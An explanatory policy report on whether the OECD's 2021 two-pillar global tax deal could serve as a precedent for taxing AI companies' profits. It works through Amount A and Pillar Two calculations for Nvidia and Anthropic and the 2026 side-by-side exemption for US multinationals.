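# The OECD Pillar One and Pillar Two Tax Deal as a Precedent for Taxing AI Profits

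## What did countries agree in 2021, and why is the deal invoked for AI profits?

In October 2021, more than 130 countries and jurisdictions joined the two-pillar agreement, a deal on taxing large multinational companies. They negotiated it at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose own members are mostly rich countries, through a wider group called the Inclusive Framework, which now has some 147 members. Pillar One would let a country tax part of a company's profit because the company has customers there. Pillar Two sets a minimum tax rate of 15%. The deal contains no rules specific to AI, but several writers on the economics of AI take it as the model, or at least the starting point, for taxing AI companies' profits across borders.

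### Where a company pays tax

The rules that decide which country may tax a company date from the 1920s, and governments have since written them into thousands of bilateral treaties. Under most of these treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning a physical presence such as an office or a factory. This worked reasonably well when companies needed people and premises in a country to sell there. Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026) gives the example of Facebook, which has some 65 million users in Bangladesh, more than a third of the population, but no office there. Tax lawyers call a country where a company has customers or users a "market country". Under the permanent establishment rule, Bangladesh cannot tax Facebook's profit just because it is one.

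Even countries that host a company's offices may find little profit there to tax. A multinational group (a parent company and its subsidiaries in several countries) can sign a contract that transfers a patent or a piece of software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, without the expense of moving a factory. The other subsidiaries then pay that subsidiary to use it. These payments lower taxable profit in high-tax countries and raise it in the low-tax country, so the group pays less tax on the same total profit.

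This practice, known as profit shifting, has grown a great deal. Brosy (2025), in *A Primer on Digital Service Taxes and the OECD's Two Pillars*, reports estimates that multinationals earned about 5% of all corporate profit in 1990 and shifted a tenth of it to tax havens. By 2019 they earned close to 20% and shifted more than 35% of that. The shifted share of the world's corporate profit therefore rose from about 0.5% to about 7%. Apple is the notorious case. According to *Global tax reform is the key to a fair AI economy*, a newspaper column in DT Next, its Irish subsidiaries paid as little as 0.005% tax on its European profits, and the European Union eventually ordered the company to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. The column warns that OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same, since their profits would also come mostly from software.

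### Economic rent

Economists have a separate reason to be interested in very high technology profits, because part of them may be economic rent, which is profit above what is needed to keep capital and effort in their present use. Suppose a company invests $10 billion in an AI model and the data centres that run it, and its investors would accept a return of $1 billion a year. If the company earns $4 billion a year, $1 billion is the normal return and $3 billion is rent. A 50% tax on the rent takes $1.5 billion and leaves $2.5 billion, so the investment is still well worth making. A 50% tax on the whole profit of a rival that earns only the normal $1 billion would leave its investors $500 million, and next time they would put their money elsewhere.

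That is the argument for taxing rents heavily and normal returns lightly or not at all. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply it to AI, where they think a few dominant firms may earn substantial monopoly rents. They also point out that rents are hard to identify in practice, because a high profit may only be the reward for a risk that succeeded. If four companies each invest $10 billion, investors might require an average return of $1 billion a year per company. If three then earn nothing and the fourth earns $4 billion a year, the average is exactly what investors required. None of the $4 billion is rent, and taxing it as rent would discourage the next four companies from investing.

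### The bargain

The OECD began a project against profit shifting in 2013 and finished its first round in 2015. That round did not solve the problem of companies with users but no premises in a country, and European governments began to act alone. France introduced one of the first digital services taxes, a tax on the revenue that large digital companies earn from users or customers in the country, in 2019. Italy, the United Kingdom and Spain followed within two years. The French tax is 3% of that revenue and applies to groups with more than €750 million of revenue worldwide and at least €25 million in France. Because the tax is on revenue, the government does not have to establish where the group made its profit, and a company that makes a loss still owes it.

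Most of the companies in question were American, and the US government regarded the taxes as discriminatory. The United States had its own measure against profit shifting, a 10.5% minimum tax on US companies' foreign income, introduced in its 2017 tax reform. Brosy credits this tax with inspiring a central rule of Pillar Two. A country that already taxes its own companies' foreign profits has an interest in other countries doing the same, since otherwise its companies compete at a disadvantage.

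The 2021 agreement joined the two issues. Market countries would get a share of the profits they had been trying to reach, most governments with digital services taxes agreed to repeal them once Pillar One was adopted, and everyone would apply a minimum tax. The final terms were short:

- **Pillar One** gives market countries the right to tax a slice of the profits of the very largest and most profitable groups, whether or not those groups have premises there. A common formula decides how much profit each country may tax.
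- **Pillar Two** requires large multinationals to pay an effective rate of at least 15% in every country where they operate. If a country taxes them less, it can collect the difference itself, and if it does not, the parent company's country or other countries can.

Pillar One has never taken effect. The United States withdrew its support for the deal in January 2025 and has since won an exemption for its multinationals from most of Pillar Two. Most proposals to use the deal for AI come from people who know about these setbacks.

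### The Windfall Trust's proposal

The most developed of them is *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, an essay from the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the economic gains from AI. The essay gives two reasons to expect that very capable AI would erode tax bases.

One is a shift of income from labour to capital, which most countries tax less. When a job costs an employer $100,000, the state collects $34,900 of it in income tax and social contributions, on the OECD average that the Windfall Trust cites. If an AI system does the job and the whole sum becomes profit, the average corporate tax rate of 20.2% brings in $20,200, and less once the company deducts its spending on computing. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the computing spending is another company's income and shareholders may later pay tax on dividends. The Windfall Trust also acknowledges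 that fast growth could close part of the gap. Still, labour taxes supply about half of government revenue in developed countries and corporate taxes about 12%, so even a moderate shift would matter.

The deal is also invoked because AI could concentrate profits in a few firms and countries. In the essay's scenario, two to ten "superstar firms" dominate each industry and have few employees outside a handful of countries that lead in AI. Google already pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, which supplies less than half of its revenue. If such companies took over more of the world economy, most governments would lose wages they now tax without gaining profits to tax instead.

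The Windfall Trust would change one pillar to address each of these problems. Pillar One currently reallocates 25% of residual profit, meaning profit above 10% of revenue, to market countries. The essay would raise that share gradually to 30%, 40% or 50%. At 50%, a country that supplies a tenth of a group's revenue could tax 5% of the group's residual profit instead of 2.5%. The Windfall Trust says this would leave total tax unchanged and only spread it over more countries. That is true only if the countries that gain the profit tax it at the same rate as the countries that lose it. Profit that moved from a tax haven to France, for example, would bear more tax than before.

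The essay suggests raising Pillar Two's minimum rate from 15% to perhaps 25%, which it roughly estimates would be worth at least $400 billion a year. The 15% minimum works as a floor because it is below most countries' ordinary corporate rates, but a 25% minimum would be above many of them. A country with a 20% corporate tax would still charge local businesses 20%, while multinationals paid 25%. The Windfall Trust describes this as the top rung of a ladder, with the Inclusive Framework setting the rate for the largest and most profitable groups and each country setting the lower rates as it likes.

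Pillar Two, the rule this description builds on, applies to groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue, however thin their margins, so a supermarket chain would fall into the top bracket alongside an AI company. A tax aimed at rents would therefore need a new threshold as well as a new rate. The essay acknowledges other drawbacks, including that companies might split themselves up to avoid the top bracket. That is less of a concern under Pillar Two than under a national tax, because the threshold counts the whole group's revenue, and creating a subsidiary wouldn't reduce that total.

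The Windfall Trust expects its plan to meet "deep skepticism" from anyone who has worked with the Inclusive Framework. It grants that countries see taxing rights as close to zero-sum and that the present rates were hard-won compromises. It answers that the plan is for the long term, "not a gameplan for 2026", and that American politics may change, since the deal's prospects looked much better in 2024 under President Biden. It also argues that crises make radical ideas acceptable, as when the Second World War led to the Bretton Woods monetary system and COVID-19 led governments to send money directly to citizens.

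Neither answer is very strong. Under Biden, Democrats tried and failed to bring US law into line with Pillar Two through the Build Back Better Act of 2021, so a friendly president is not enough. The historical examples are also easier cases. Governments could send out COVID payments without international agreement. Bretton Woods did need one, but the strongest economy of the day led the effort. A higher Pillar One share would require the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, to give up tax revenue to other countries.

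### Other uses of the deal

T20 South Africa's *Taxing the AI revolution*, a commentary addressed to leaders of the G20 group of large economies, asks for less. It calls on governments to quickly implement the 15% minimum tax and finalise a fair framework for taxing digital services and "AI-centric businesses". It also proposes a G20 study group on long-term tax policy that might consider taxing extreme automation. The commentary treats the deal as unfinished work that AI makes more urgent, but does not explain how rules for AI businesses would differ from rules for digital ones.

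Others draw narrower lessons from the deal. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor at the University of Geneva, cites the two pillars as a warning about how long a global tax takes to put in place. The OECD project began in 2013, and the first countries did not apply the minimum tax until 2024. Oberson argues that a tax on AI would also have to be global, so the study of it should start now. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, a paper on how much of AI's rents the public can capture, cites the coordination on minimum taxes as evidence that companies shift profits when governments act separately. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits*, Mona Sloane and Ekkehard Ernst consider the deal a significant advance but note that it does not explicitly address AI.

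Some of the best-known work on taxing AI doesn't use the precedent. Korinek and Lockwood supply much of the theory for taxing AI rents, but their reference list includes nothing on the two pillars. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts its options by whether an American city, state or the federal government could adopt them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that a highly automated economy would need a global tax on capital, because robot factories could be located anywhere. Its example of successful pressure, however, is a 2010 law in which the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American account holders, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. That law is a precedent for the United States imposing rules on other countries, and a tax on American AI companies would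 require nearly the reverse.

Human Rights Watch looks instead to a United Nations tax treaty that governments could adopt in 2027. The United States has walked out of the treaty negotiations too.

### What a precedent has to show

Anyone who calls the 2021 deal a precedent for taxing AI profits is making three claims, and the deal could support one without supporting another.

1. **Countries can agree.** Governments with opposed interests can settle on common rules for taxing multinationals, and can then put them into law.
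2. **The rules reach AI profits.** Thresholds and formulas that negotiators wrote with an earlier generation of companies in mind would also catch what AI companies earn, including the rents.
3. **The rules hold when the home country objects.** Other countries can go on collecting the tax although the government of the country where the companies have their headquarters opposes it.

The Windfall Trust's remarks on feasibility address the first claim, that governments could be brought to agree, and the essay largely assumes the second. It names OpenAI as a company the rules should cover but doesn't calculate what OpenAI would owe. The DT Next column calls both reforms necessary but says they are unlikely to help governments tax AI companies in the near term, because many of them have yet to make a taxable profit. It recommends digital services taxes as a stopgap, although the 2021 deal was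 supposed to end them.

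## Would the two pillars reach the profits of AI companies?

Pillar One would let market countries tax about $30 billion of Nvidia's latest annual profit. They would get nothing from Anthropic, which still loses money. Pillar Two would currently add little to either company's tax bill.

### How Pillar One divides profit

Negotiators call the part of Pillar One that moves taxing rights "Amount A". In October 2023 the OECD published a draft treaty to put it into effect, with an overview, *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023). The calculation has four main steps:

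1. The rules cover a group if its worldwide revenue is above €20 billion and its pre-tax profit is above 10% of that revenue. They leave out mining and oil, regulated financial services, defence and some mainly domestic businesses.
2. The group works out where its customers use what it sells. A country qualifies for a share if these sales exceed €1 million there, or €250,000 if its GDP is below €40 billion.
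3. The group subtracts 10% of its revenue from its profit. What remains is residual profit, and the qualifying countries share the right to tax a quarter of it, in proportion to sales.
4. Countries that already tax this profit give relief, so that the group doesn't pay twice. The duty falls first on the countries where the group earns most relative to its payroll and depreciation, typically those where it holds its patents and software.

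Suppose a company has revenue of €60 billion and profit of €24 billion. Its residual profit is the €18 billion above 10% of revenue, and the market countries may tax a quarter of that, or €4.5 billion. A country with 10% of the sales may tax €450 million of profit. At a 25% tax rate, it collects €112.5 million.

That is a modest sum on €6 billion of local sales. A digital services tax at France's 3% rate would collect €180 million if it applied to all those sales. With a 25% tax rate, the yield of Amount A as a share of local sales is 25% × 25% × (profit margin − 10%), which exceeds 3% only if the company's profit margin is above 58%.

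The thresholds apply to almost every industry, but in practice they disproportionately capture technology companies. Linklaters' *OECD publishes treaty to shake up taxing rights over tech multinationals* identifies the sector as likely to be among the most affected. The law firm could not tell which companies would pay more overall, however, because the treaty would also abolish digital services taxes.

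### Nvidia and Anthropic

Nvidia (2026), the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $215.9 billion and pre-tax profit of $141.5 billion for the year to January 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts this autumn because it plans to sell shares to the public. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), it had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. The formula gives:

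| | Invented company | Nvidia, year to January 2026 | Anthropic, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €60bn | $215.9bn | $33.2bn |
| Profit | €24bn | $141.5bn | −$1.3bn (operating) |
| 10% of revenue | €6bn | $21.6bn | $3.3bn |
| Residual profit | €18bn | $119.9bn | none |
| Reallocated (25%) | €4.5bn | $30.0bn | none |

Nvidia's $30 billion is large compared with the roughly $200 billion a year that the OECD expected Amount A to reallocate from all groups together, an estimate based on 2021 data and summarised by KPMG (2023). Nvidia's profits have also kept growing. Its net income for the first half of the following fiscal year was $118 billion, according to Nvidia's second-quarter results (2026), almost as much as in the whole of the previous year.

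The calculation leaves out several adjustments. Nvidia's pre-tax profit includes $8.9 billion of gains on shares in other companies, and the treaty removes some gains of this kind. If all of them were excluded, the reallocated amount would be $27.7 billion. The treaty also reduces a country's share if that country already taxes some of the group's residual profit under existing rules.

More importantly, most of the $30 billion would probably stay in the United States, which is Nvidia's largest market as well as its home. Customers with headquarters outside the United States supplied 31% of revenue, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. If 31% of sales also counted as foreign under the treaty, other countries could tax about $9 billion. This estimate is rough because chips are often used outside the country where the customer has its headquarters. American cloud companies run data centres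 abroad, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre sales to Taiwanese customers were for end customers in the United States and Europe.

Chips and chatbots also have different customers. The treaty assigns sales to the place where the end customer uses the product, which for a chip is presumably the data centre. A country with millions of chatbot users and no data centres would therefore be able to tax very little of Nvidia's profit.

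Anthropic already passes the revenue threshold but fails the profit test. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion on revenue of $17 billion, a margin of 8.5%, still below 10%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company puts its adjusted margin at 15%, but that figure also excludes pay in shares, and the treaty starts from the ordinary accounts. Even a 15% margin would have produced only about $0.2 billion for the quarter to share among all market countries.

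The table uses Anthropic's operating loss because its net loss of $104 billion for the nine months mostly reflects the rising value of its convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. The treaty lets groups set earlier losses against later profits, so if the accounting charge for that increase counted as a loss, Anthropic could earn roughly another $100 billion before Amount A applied.

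OpenAI is further from making a profit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites reports that the company spends well over a dollar for each dollar of revenue and doesn't expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030.

The DT Next column argues that a tax on profits cannot help much while AI companies have none. That is true of the best-known model developers but not of the industry as a whole. More than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses went on computing and infrastructure, which is revenue for cloud companies and, in turn, chipmakers. For every $100 of sales, Nvidia made about $66 before tax, while Anthropic lost about $4.

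The pillars have an advantage here because they are not specific to AI. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a government designing an AI tax must choose whether to tax developers, companies that deploy the models or data-centre owners, and must separate AI activity from everything else. Amount A avoids both problems by applying to any sufficiently large and profitable group. Hebous and Klemm (2026) favour this general approach in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, arguing for taxes that capture the rents of the digital era rather than taxes on AI itself.

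The drawback is that a group's AI results are combined with those of its other businesses. If Google spends heavily on AI, that spending reduces the residual profit from its search advertising. A profitable cloud division could also escape Amount A if it belonged to a retailer with thin margins. But under an exception in the treaty, if the group as a whole fails the tests, Amount A can still apply to a division that passes them on its own and appears separately in the accounts.

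### How Pillar Two sets the minimum

Pillar Two covers many more companies, because its revenue threshold is only €750 million in at least two of the previous four years. Anthropic passed that threshold in 2025 and 2026, so the rules should apply to it from 2027.

For each country, the group divides its tax by its profit to get its effective tax rate. If the rate is below 15%, the gap is the top-up rate. The group applies this to its profit after an exclusion for real activity, equal in the long run to 5% of its payroll in the country and 5% of the book value of its tangible assets there, such as buildings and machines:

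top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − 5% of payroll − 5% of tangible assets)

If a group earns €10 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, and has payroll and assets there worth €2 billion in total, the exclusion is €0.1 billion. The group then owes 10% of €9.9 billion, or €0.99 billion.

Now suppose it has €40 billion of data centres and €0.4 billion of payroll in the country. The exclusion rises to €2.02 billion and the top-up tax falls to about €0.80 billion. Higher percentages apply until 2032, and the 2026 rates of 9.4% for payroll and 7.4% for assets would cut the tax to about €0.70 billion. The exclusion therefore reduces the top-up tax for companies that own a lot of hardware, but saving €0.2 billion or €0.3 billion a year is a weak reason to build €40 billion of data centres in a particular country.

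Three rules determine who collects the money, in this order:

1. The country where the group booked the profit can collect it through a **domestic top-up tax**.
2. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country collects it under the **income inclusion rule**.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the **undertaxed profits rule**. They divide it according to their shares of the group's employees and tangible assets, with equal weight on each.

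If the €0.99 billion fell under the undertaxed profits rule, a country with 20% of the employees and 10% of the assets in the participating countries would get 15% of it, or about €0.15 billion.

None of these rules depend on where a company's customers are. If millions of people in a country pay for an AI service but the provider has no subsidiary or branch there, that country collects nothing under Pillar Two.

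A group with no profit in any country owes no top-up tax. But the tax is calculated separately for each country, so a group that loses money overall can still owe it on profits that a subsidiary books in a tax haven. The DT Next objection is therefore slightly weaker against Pillar Two than against Amount A.

### Fast write-offs and research credits

AI companies spend heavily on equipment and research, both of which governments often subsidise through the tax system. Pillar Two treats the two kinds of subsidy very differently.

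A US law of July 2025 again lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they start using it. A company that buys enough chips may therefore pay almost no tax that year. It will pay more later because it has used up its deductions, so Pillar Two counts the postponed tax, at a rate of up to 15%, as already paid. For many other kinds of postponed tax, the rules withdraw this credit if the payment doesn't come due within five years, but they set no such deadline for tangible assets such as chips. A company that buys more chips every year can therefore keep postponing its tax without triggering a top-up tax.

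A research credit reduces tax permanently. Suppose a company with €10 billion of profit owes €1.5 billion of tax, or 15%, before claiming a research credit of €0.5 billion. If the credit can only reduce the tax bill, as in the United States, the effective rate falls to 10%. If the government also pays the credit in cash to companies that owe no tax, Pillar Two treats it as income instead, and the rate falls only to 14.3% (€1.5 billion divided by €10.5 billion).

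Governments could benefit from this difference by relabelling their subsidies. In January 2026 the Inclusive Framework relaxed the rules to let companies count many research and production credits as tax paid, up to a cap that depends on their payroll or depreciation in the country. Companies with large data centres have a high cap because they have a lot of depreciation.

### Profit that stays in the United States

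Nvidia booked $123.2 billion of its $141.5 billion pre-tax profit in the United States, according to *Income Taxes*, a note to its annual accounts, so profit shifting is not the main issue. A parent company's country applies the income inclusion rule only to subsidiaries abroad, and the United States has no domestic top-up tax that meets the Pillar Two rules. Other countries could therefore tax this profit only through the undertaxed profits rule, but the side-by-side arrangement of January 2026 now exempts American groups from that rule.

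Even without the exemption, they would collect little from Nvidia. The note shows $18.0 billion of federal and state tax on the US profit, an effective rate of 14.6%. Raising the rate to 15% would add about $0.5 billion in tax. But the 14.6% rate reflects a one-off $711 million reduction in state taxes, which came from a change in how much Nvidia expected to use past tax benefits. Pillar Two ignores such changes, and without this one the rate would be 15.2%. A full calculation would make other adjustments in both directions, but Nvidia is clearly close to the 15% minimum.

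Nvidia pays less than the ordinary federal rate of 21%, partly because of a deduction for certain export income. The deduction, designed to encourage American companies to keep patents and software at home, saved Nvidia $4.2 billion. Since 2026 the effective federal rate on this income has been about 14%, up from 13.1%. If an AI company earned $10 billion of such income and had no other tax breaks, its tax would fall only $100 million short of the 15% minimum, before state taxes and the exclusion. A deeper American tax cut would widen the gap, and the exemption would stop other countries from collecting the difference.

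### Whether the formulas find rent

Amount A's 10% profit-margin threshold is a poor estimate of where economic rent begins, because the normal return depends on how much capital investors put in, which the formula leaves out.

A hypothetical cloud company with €200 billion of data centres must earn €16 billion a year to give its investors the 8% return they require. If it earns exactly that on revenue of €50 billion, it has no rent. But its margin is 32%, so €11 billion counts as residual profit under Amount A, and €2.75 billion of that is reallocated. A software company with the same revenue and only €5 billion of capital needs to earn €0.4 billion for the same return. If it earns €5 billion, €4.6 billion of that is rent, but Amount A reallocates nothing because the company's margin is only 10%.

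Korinek and Lockwood raise the problem that high profits may be the reward for a risky investment that paid off. The allowance for past losses corrects part of this problem, because it covers the company's own earlier losses but not those of rivals that took the same risk and failed.

Pillar Two's exclusion is closer to a normal return because it grows with the assets a company uses. It gives no allowance for what a company spent on developing a model, except the part counted in payroll or equipment. Because Pillar Two only raises a company's tax rate to 15%, a monopoly that already pays 15% owes nothing extra.

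### A simulation of taxes on AI rent

Wossnig's June 2026 simulation asks which taxes could reach AI rent if model developers do become very profitable. It represents a country like the United Kingdom that buys its AI from a foreign owner. The owner's rent is a quarter of the value added in the part of the economy that does cognitive work, and eventually about 13% of the country's whole output. Local businesses pay it as a licence fee and deduct it from their taxable profit. Once automation is far advanced, the results are:

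| Tax | Revenue, % of output | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 0.0 | 69% |
| With a 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| With a 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| With a 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad | 4.0 | 40% |

The zero result for corporate tax follows largely from the assumptions that the licence fee is deductible and that competition drives the remaining profit on machines to nothing. Wossnig chose the size of the rent for illustration rather than estimating it from data, although the ranking held when he varied the owner's share from 10% to 40%. The levy applies to AI value added and rent, a narrower base than the gross sales that real digital services taxes use. The 30% rate on licence fees is higher than most tax treaties allow.

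The levies also have drawbacks in Wossnig's model. When the owner could supply less AI in response to tax, output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level, though revenue still rose with the tax rate. In another test with several taxes in force, the owner booked more of the rent in low-tax countries, and revenue fell from 7.6% to 5.3% of output.

Amount A would raise more than the simulation's corporate tax because it starts from the AI owner's worldwide profit, which includes the licence fees. But even if the whole rent counted as residual profit, the importing country could tax only a quarter of it. At a 25% rate, that would raise about 0.8% of output, less than a quarter of what the levy raises. Pillar Two could take up to 15% of the rent if the owner booked it in a country with no corporate tax, but most or all of that money would go to governments other than the importing country's.

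The simulation also assumes that competition removes the profit on computing hardware while the owner of the AI model keeps a lasting margin. So far, Nvidia has earned the margin and Anthropic has made a loss. A levy on sales of AI services would fall first on companies like Anthropic, and would reduce Nvidia's profit only if its customers responded by buying fewer chips or negotiating lower prices.

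## Why did Pillar One stall, and how did US companies leave most of Pillar Two?

Pillar One stalled because Amount A needs a treaty that cannot take effect without the United States. Pillar Two needs only national laws, so other governments could go ahead on their own. After the United States threatened them with a retaliatory tax, they agreed to exempt US companies from two of the three collection rules.

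### The American veto over Amount A

Amount A would override parts of existing tax treaties, so governments cannot introduce it by national law alone. Under the text the OECD published in October 2023, the new treaty can take effect only after at least 30 states with a combined total of at least 600 points have ratified it. A country's points reflect its share of the parent companies of the groups in scope. The United States has 486, followed by China with 94, Hong Kong with 88 and France with 56.

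The United States has a veto because all the other countries together hold 513 points, which would fall short of 600 even if every one of them ratified. No other country has a veto, since even without China and Hong Kong the rest would hold 817 points.

The United States could still block the treaty after ratification. The states that had ratified would have to vote on a starting date, which also requires the support of states with 600 points. Any member could withdraw after five years, and the treaty would lapse if the remaining members held fewer than 550 points. Under the present allocation, an American withdrawal would be enough to end it.

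Other governments could redraft the treaty with a lower threshold, but they would gain little. Amount A requires the countries that now tax a group's residual profit to give up part of that tax. If one of those countries stays out, a market country that has an ordinary tax treaty with it gets a proportionally smaller share, according to *OECD releases Multilateral Convention to implement Pillar One Amount A* (2023) by the accounting firm EY. Nvidia booked 87% of its latest annual profit in the United States, so without American participation, market countries with a US tax treaty could not tax most of the Nvidia profit that Amount A is meant to move.

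American ratification was always unlikely. According to the tax website OECD Pillars, it takes a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which means 67 votes if all senators take part. Jefferson VanderWolk, a former head of an OECD tax division, writes in Bloomberg Government's *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* (2026) that Amount A was "effectively dead on arrival" once Congress learned in 2022 that it would cost the United States revenue. The OECD, however, estimated that worldwide revenue would rise by a net $17 billion to $32 billion a year, and that high-income countries as a group would gain.

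Brazil, Colombia and India also disagreed with parts of the treaty text, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, so the United States was not the only obstacle. Negotiators had planned a signing ceremony for the end of 2023, then missed a new deadline of June 2024. Their co-chairs still reported no consensus on 13 January 2025, according to EY (2025), a week before Donald Trump returned to office. The treaty was therefore already in serious trouble when Trump abandoned it.

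### Why staying out of Pillar Two was supposed to be pointless

Pillar Two's designers tried to avoid this problem by removing the reward for staying out. If a tax haven doesn't collect the top-up tax on a foreign group's profit, the parent company's country will. The group pays the same either way, so the haven gives up revenue if it doesn't collect the tax itself.

The undertaxed profits rule extends this logic to the parent's country by letting other countries collect top-up tax even on profit the group earns there. A government that stays out therefore loses revenue without saving its companies any tax.

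This works only if the country that stays out accepts the other countries' laws. The United States was powerful enough to get them changed. It also had a deadline, because the temporary exemption protecting American groups' US profits from the undertaxed profits rule ran out at the end of 2025.

### The threat of a retaliatory tax

On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump signed a memorandum, *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (Federal Register, 2025), declaring that the Biden administration's commitments to the deal had no force in the United States "absent an act by the Congress". This changed little legally, because Congress had never adopted those commitments. But Trump also ordered the Treasury to list countries whose tax rules were extraterritorial or disproportionately affected American companies, and to propose countermeasures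 within 60 days.

Congress soon had its own countermeasure, Section 899 of that summer's large tax and spending bill, which would have raised US taxes on companies from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair. Its targets included digital services taxes and Pillar Two's backstop. It became known as the "revenge tax", according to Meijburg's *G7 Statement on global minimum taxes* (2025).

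The other G7 members settled quickly. On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025) published a "shared understanding" that American groups should be fully excluded from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on both their domestic and foreign profits. The governments called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to this understanding. The bill became law on 4 July without the section.

In a further concession that the G7 statement did not mention, Canada announced that it would repeal its digital services tax to help its trade talks with the United States. The announcement came just before collection was due to begin on 30 June. Canada had expected the tax to raise C$5.9 billion over five years, according to *G7 agrees to exempt US multinationals from global minimum tax* (2025), an AFP report in The Edition.

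The G7 could not change Pillar Two by itself, so the proposal went to the Inclusive Framework. Its members agreed on the details, and the OECD published them on 5 January 2026 as the side-by-side arrangement. The threat of retaliation remains. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that countries which quickly write the exemption into law reduce the risk that Congress reconsiders a retaliatory tax.

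### What American groups escape and what they still owe

The exemption applies to financial years that start in 2026 or later. A group with an American parent can choose to have its top-up tax under the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule set to zero worldwide. It must still pay domestic top-up taxes in the countries that have them, and the full rules still apply to it for 2024 and 2025.

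A comparison with a French group shows how much this matters:

| Location of the low-taxed profit | Group with a French parent | Group with an American parent |
|---|---|---|
| A country with a domestic top-up tax | That country collects the top-up tax | The same |
| Another foreign country without one | France collects the top-up tax | Only the US tax on foreign profits can add to the bill |
| The United States | France collects the top-up tax | Only US taxes apply |

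The exemption is therefore worth nothing in countries with a domestic top-up tax, and is most valuable for profits in the United States and in countries without such a tax.

The exemption for US companies also weakens the incentive to adopt a domestic top-up tax. A tax haven that repeals its top-up tax no longer gives up all the revenue to other governments, because American companies keep some of it. Many companies would save little. If a subsidiary pays no local tax, the US minimum tax on foreign profits takes about 12.6%, so repealing a 15% top-up tax would save the company only about 2.4 percentage points. A company that already pays high taxes in other foreign countries could save much more, because the United States combines its foreign profits and taxes across countries.

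Two other features discourage havens from repealing their domestic top-up taxes. If a country exempts American groups, its tax loses its qualified status under Pillar Two, so it cannot easily favour them while taxing everyone else. American groups are also nearly a quarter of those in scope, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026), and the old incentive still applies to the rest.

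### Is the American minimum tax equivalent?

The US government justifies the exemption by arguing that its own taxes already serve the same purpose as Pillar Two. American companies pay a 21% federal rate at home, and the largest are also subject to a 15% minimum tax on the profits in their financial accounts. A separate minimum tax covers their foreign profits.

This second tax is the weaker part of the argument, because it applies to all foreign profits together. Zorka Milin and Thomas Georges of the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns against tax avoidance, give the example of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. Its combined rate is 10%, so a 15% minimum on the total would cost it another $10. Pillar Two applies the minimum to each country separately, so it would charge $15 on the untaxed profit. If the company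 had paid $30 in the first country, its combined rate would be 15%, and it would owe nothing more under the combined approach but still owe $15 under Pillar Two.

The actual American rate is also lower, at 12.6% to 14%. But the US tax is stricter in that it has no revenue threshold and no exclusion for payroll and tangible assets. For a subsidiary in a country with no tax, a 12.6% tax on the whole profit raises more than Pillar Two once that exclusion exceeds 16% of the profit. A factory's exclusion might be that large, but a subsidiary that holds the rights to an AI model and has few employees or machines would have a smaller one. The US tax is therefore more lenient on the kind of profit that is easiest to shift.

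The criteria for the exemption fit the American system closely. According to Skadden (2026), a country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a 15% domestic minimum tax, and comprehensive taxation of foreign income. There must also be no material risk that its large companies pay less than 15% overall on either their domestic or their foreign profits. Because the foreign rate is measured overall, high taxes in one foreign country can make up for low taxes in another. Milin and Georges write in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the arrangement makes current US policy an alternative floor. They doubt that even the domestic side would pass a strict test after the corporate tax cuts of 2017 and 2025.

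Milin and Georges call the arrangement regrettable but still prefer it to the collapse of the minimum tax or a round of punitive taxes and tariffs. Dozens of countries, including many former tax havens, can still tax the profits that American companies book there, and Milin and Georges think governments have little interest in competing to cut taxes again.

Critics cited by the tax news site RegFollower see the deal as a retreat that hands tax power to the United States in the name of pragmatic diplomacy. They have a point about fairness. American groups include many of the world's most powerful companies, and they now face looser rules than their foreign competitors because their government could threaten other governments. But the critics object to who gets special treatment, while Milin and Georges compare the deal with what would probably have happened without it. Milin and Georges have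 the stronger case on that comparison because the domestic top-up taxes survived.

Other countries can ask for the same treatment. The United States was the only country on the OECD's list in January 2026, and Milin and Georges expect eligible countries to get their next opportunity in 2027 and 2028. Few tax systems resemble the American one closely enough to qualify without new laws. A country can also seek a narrower exemption that protects only its companies' home profits from the undertaxed profits rule. The Inclusive Framework will review the arrangement by 2029, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026). Successful requests before then would leave the undertaxed profits rule with fewer companies to cover.

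### Digital services taxes after the truce

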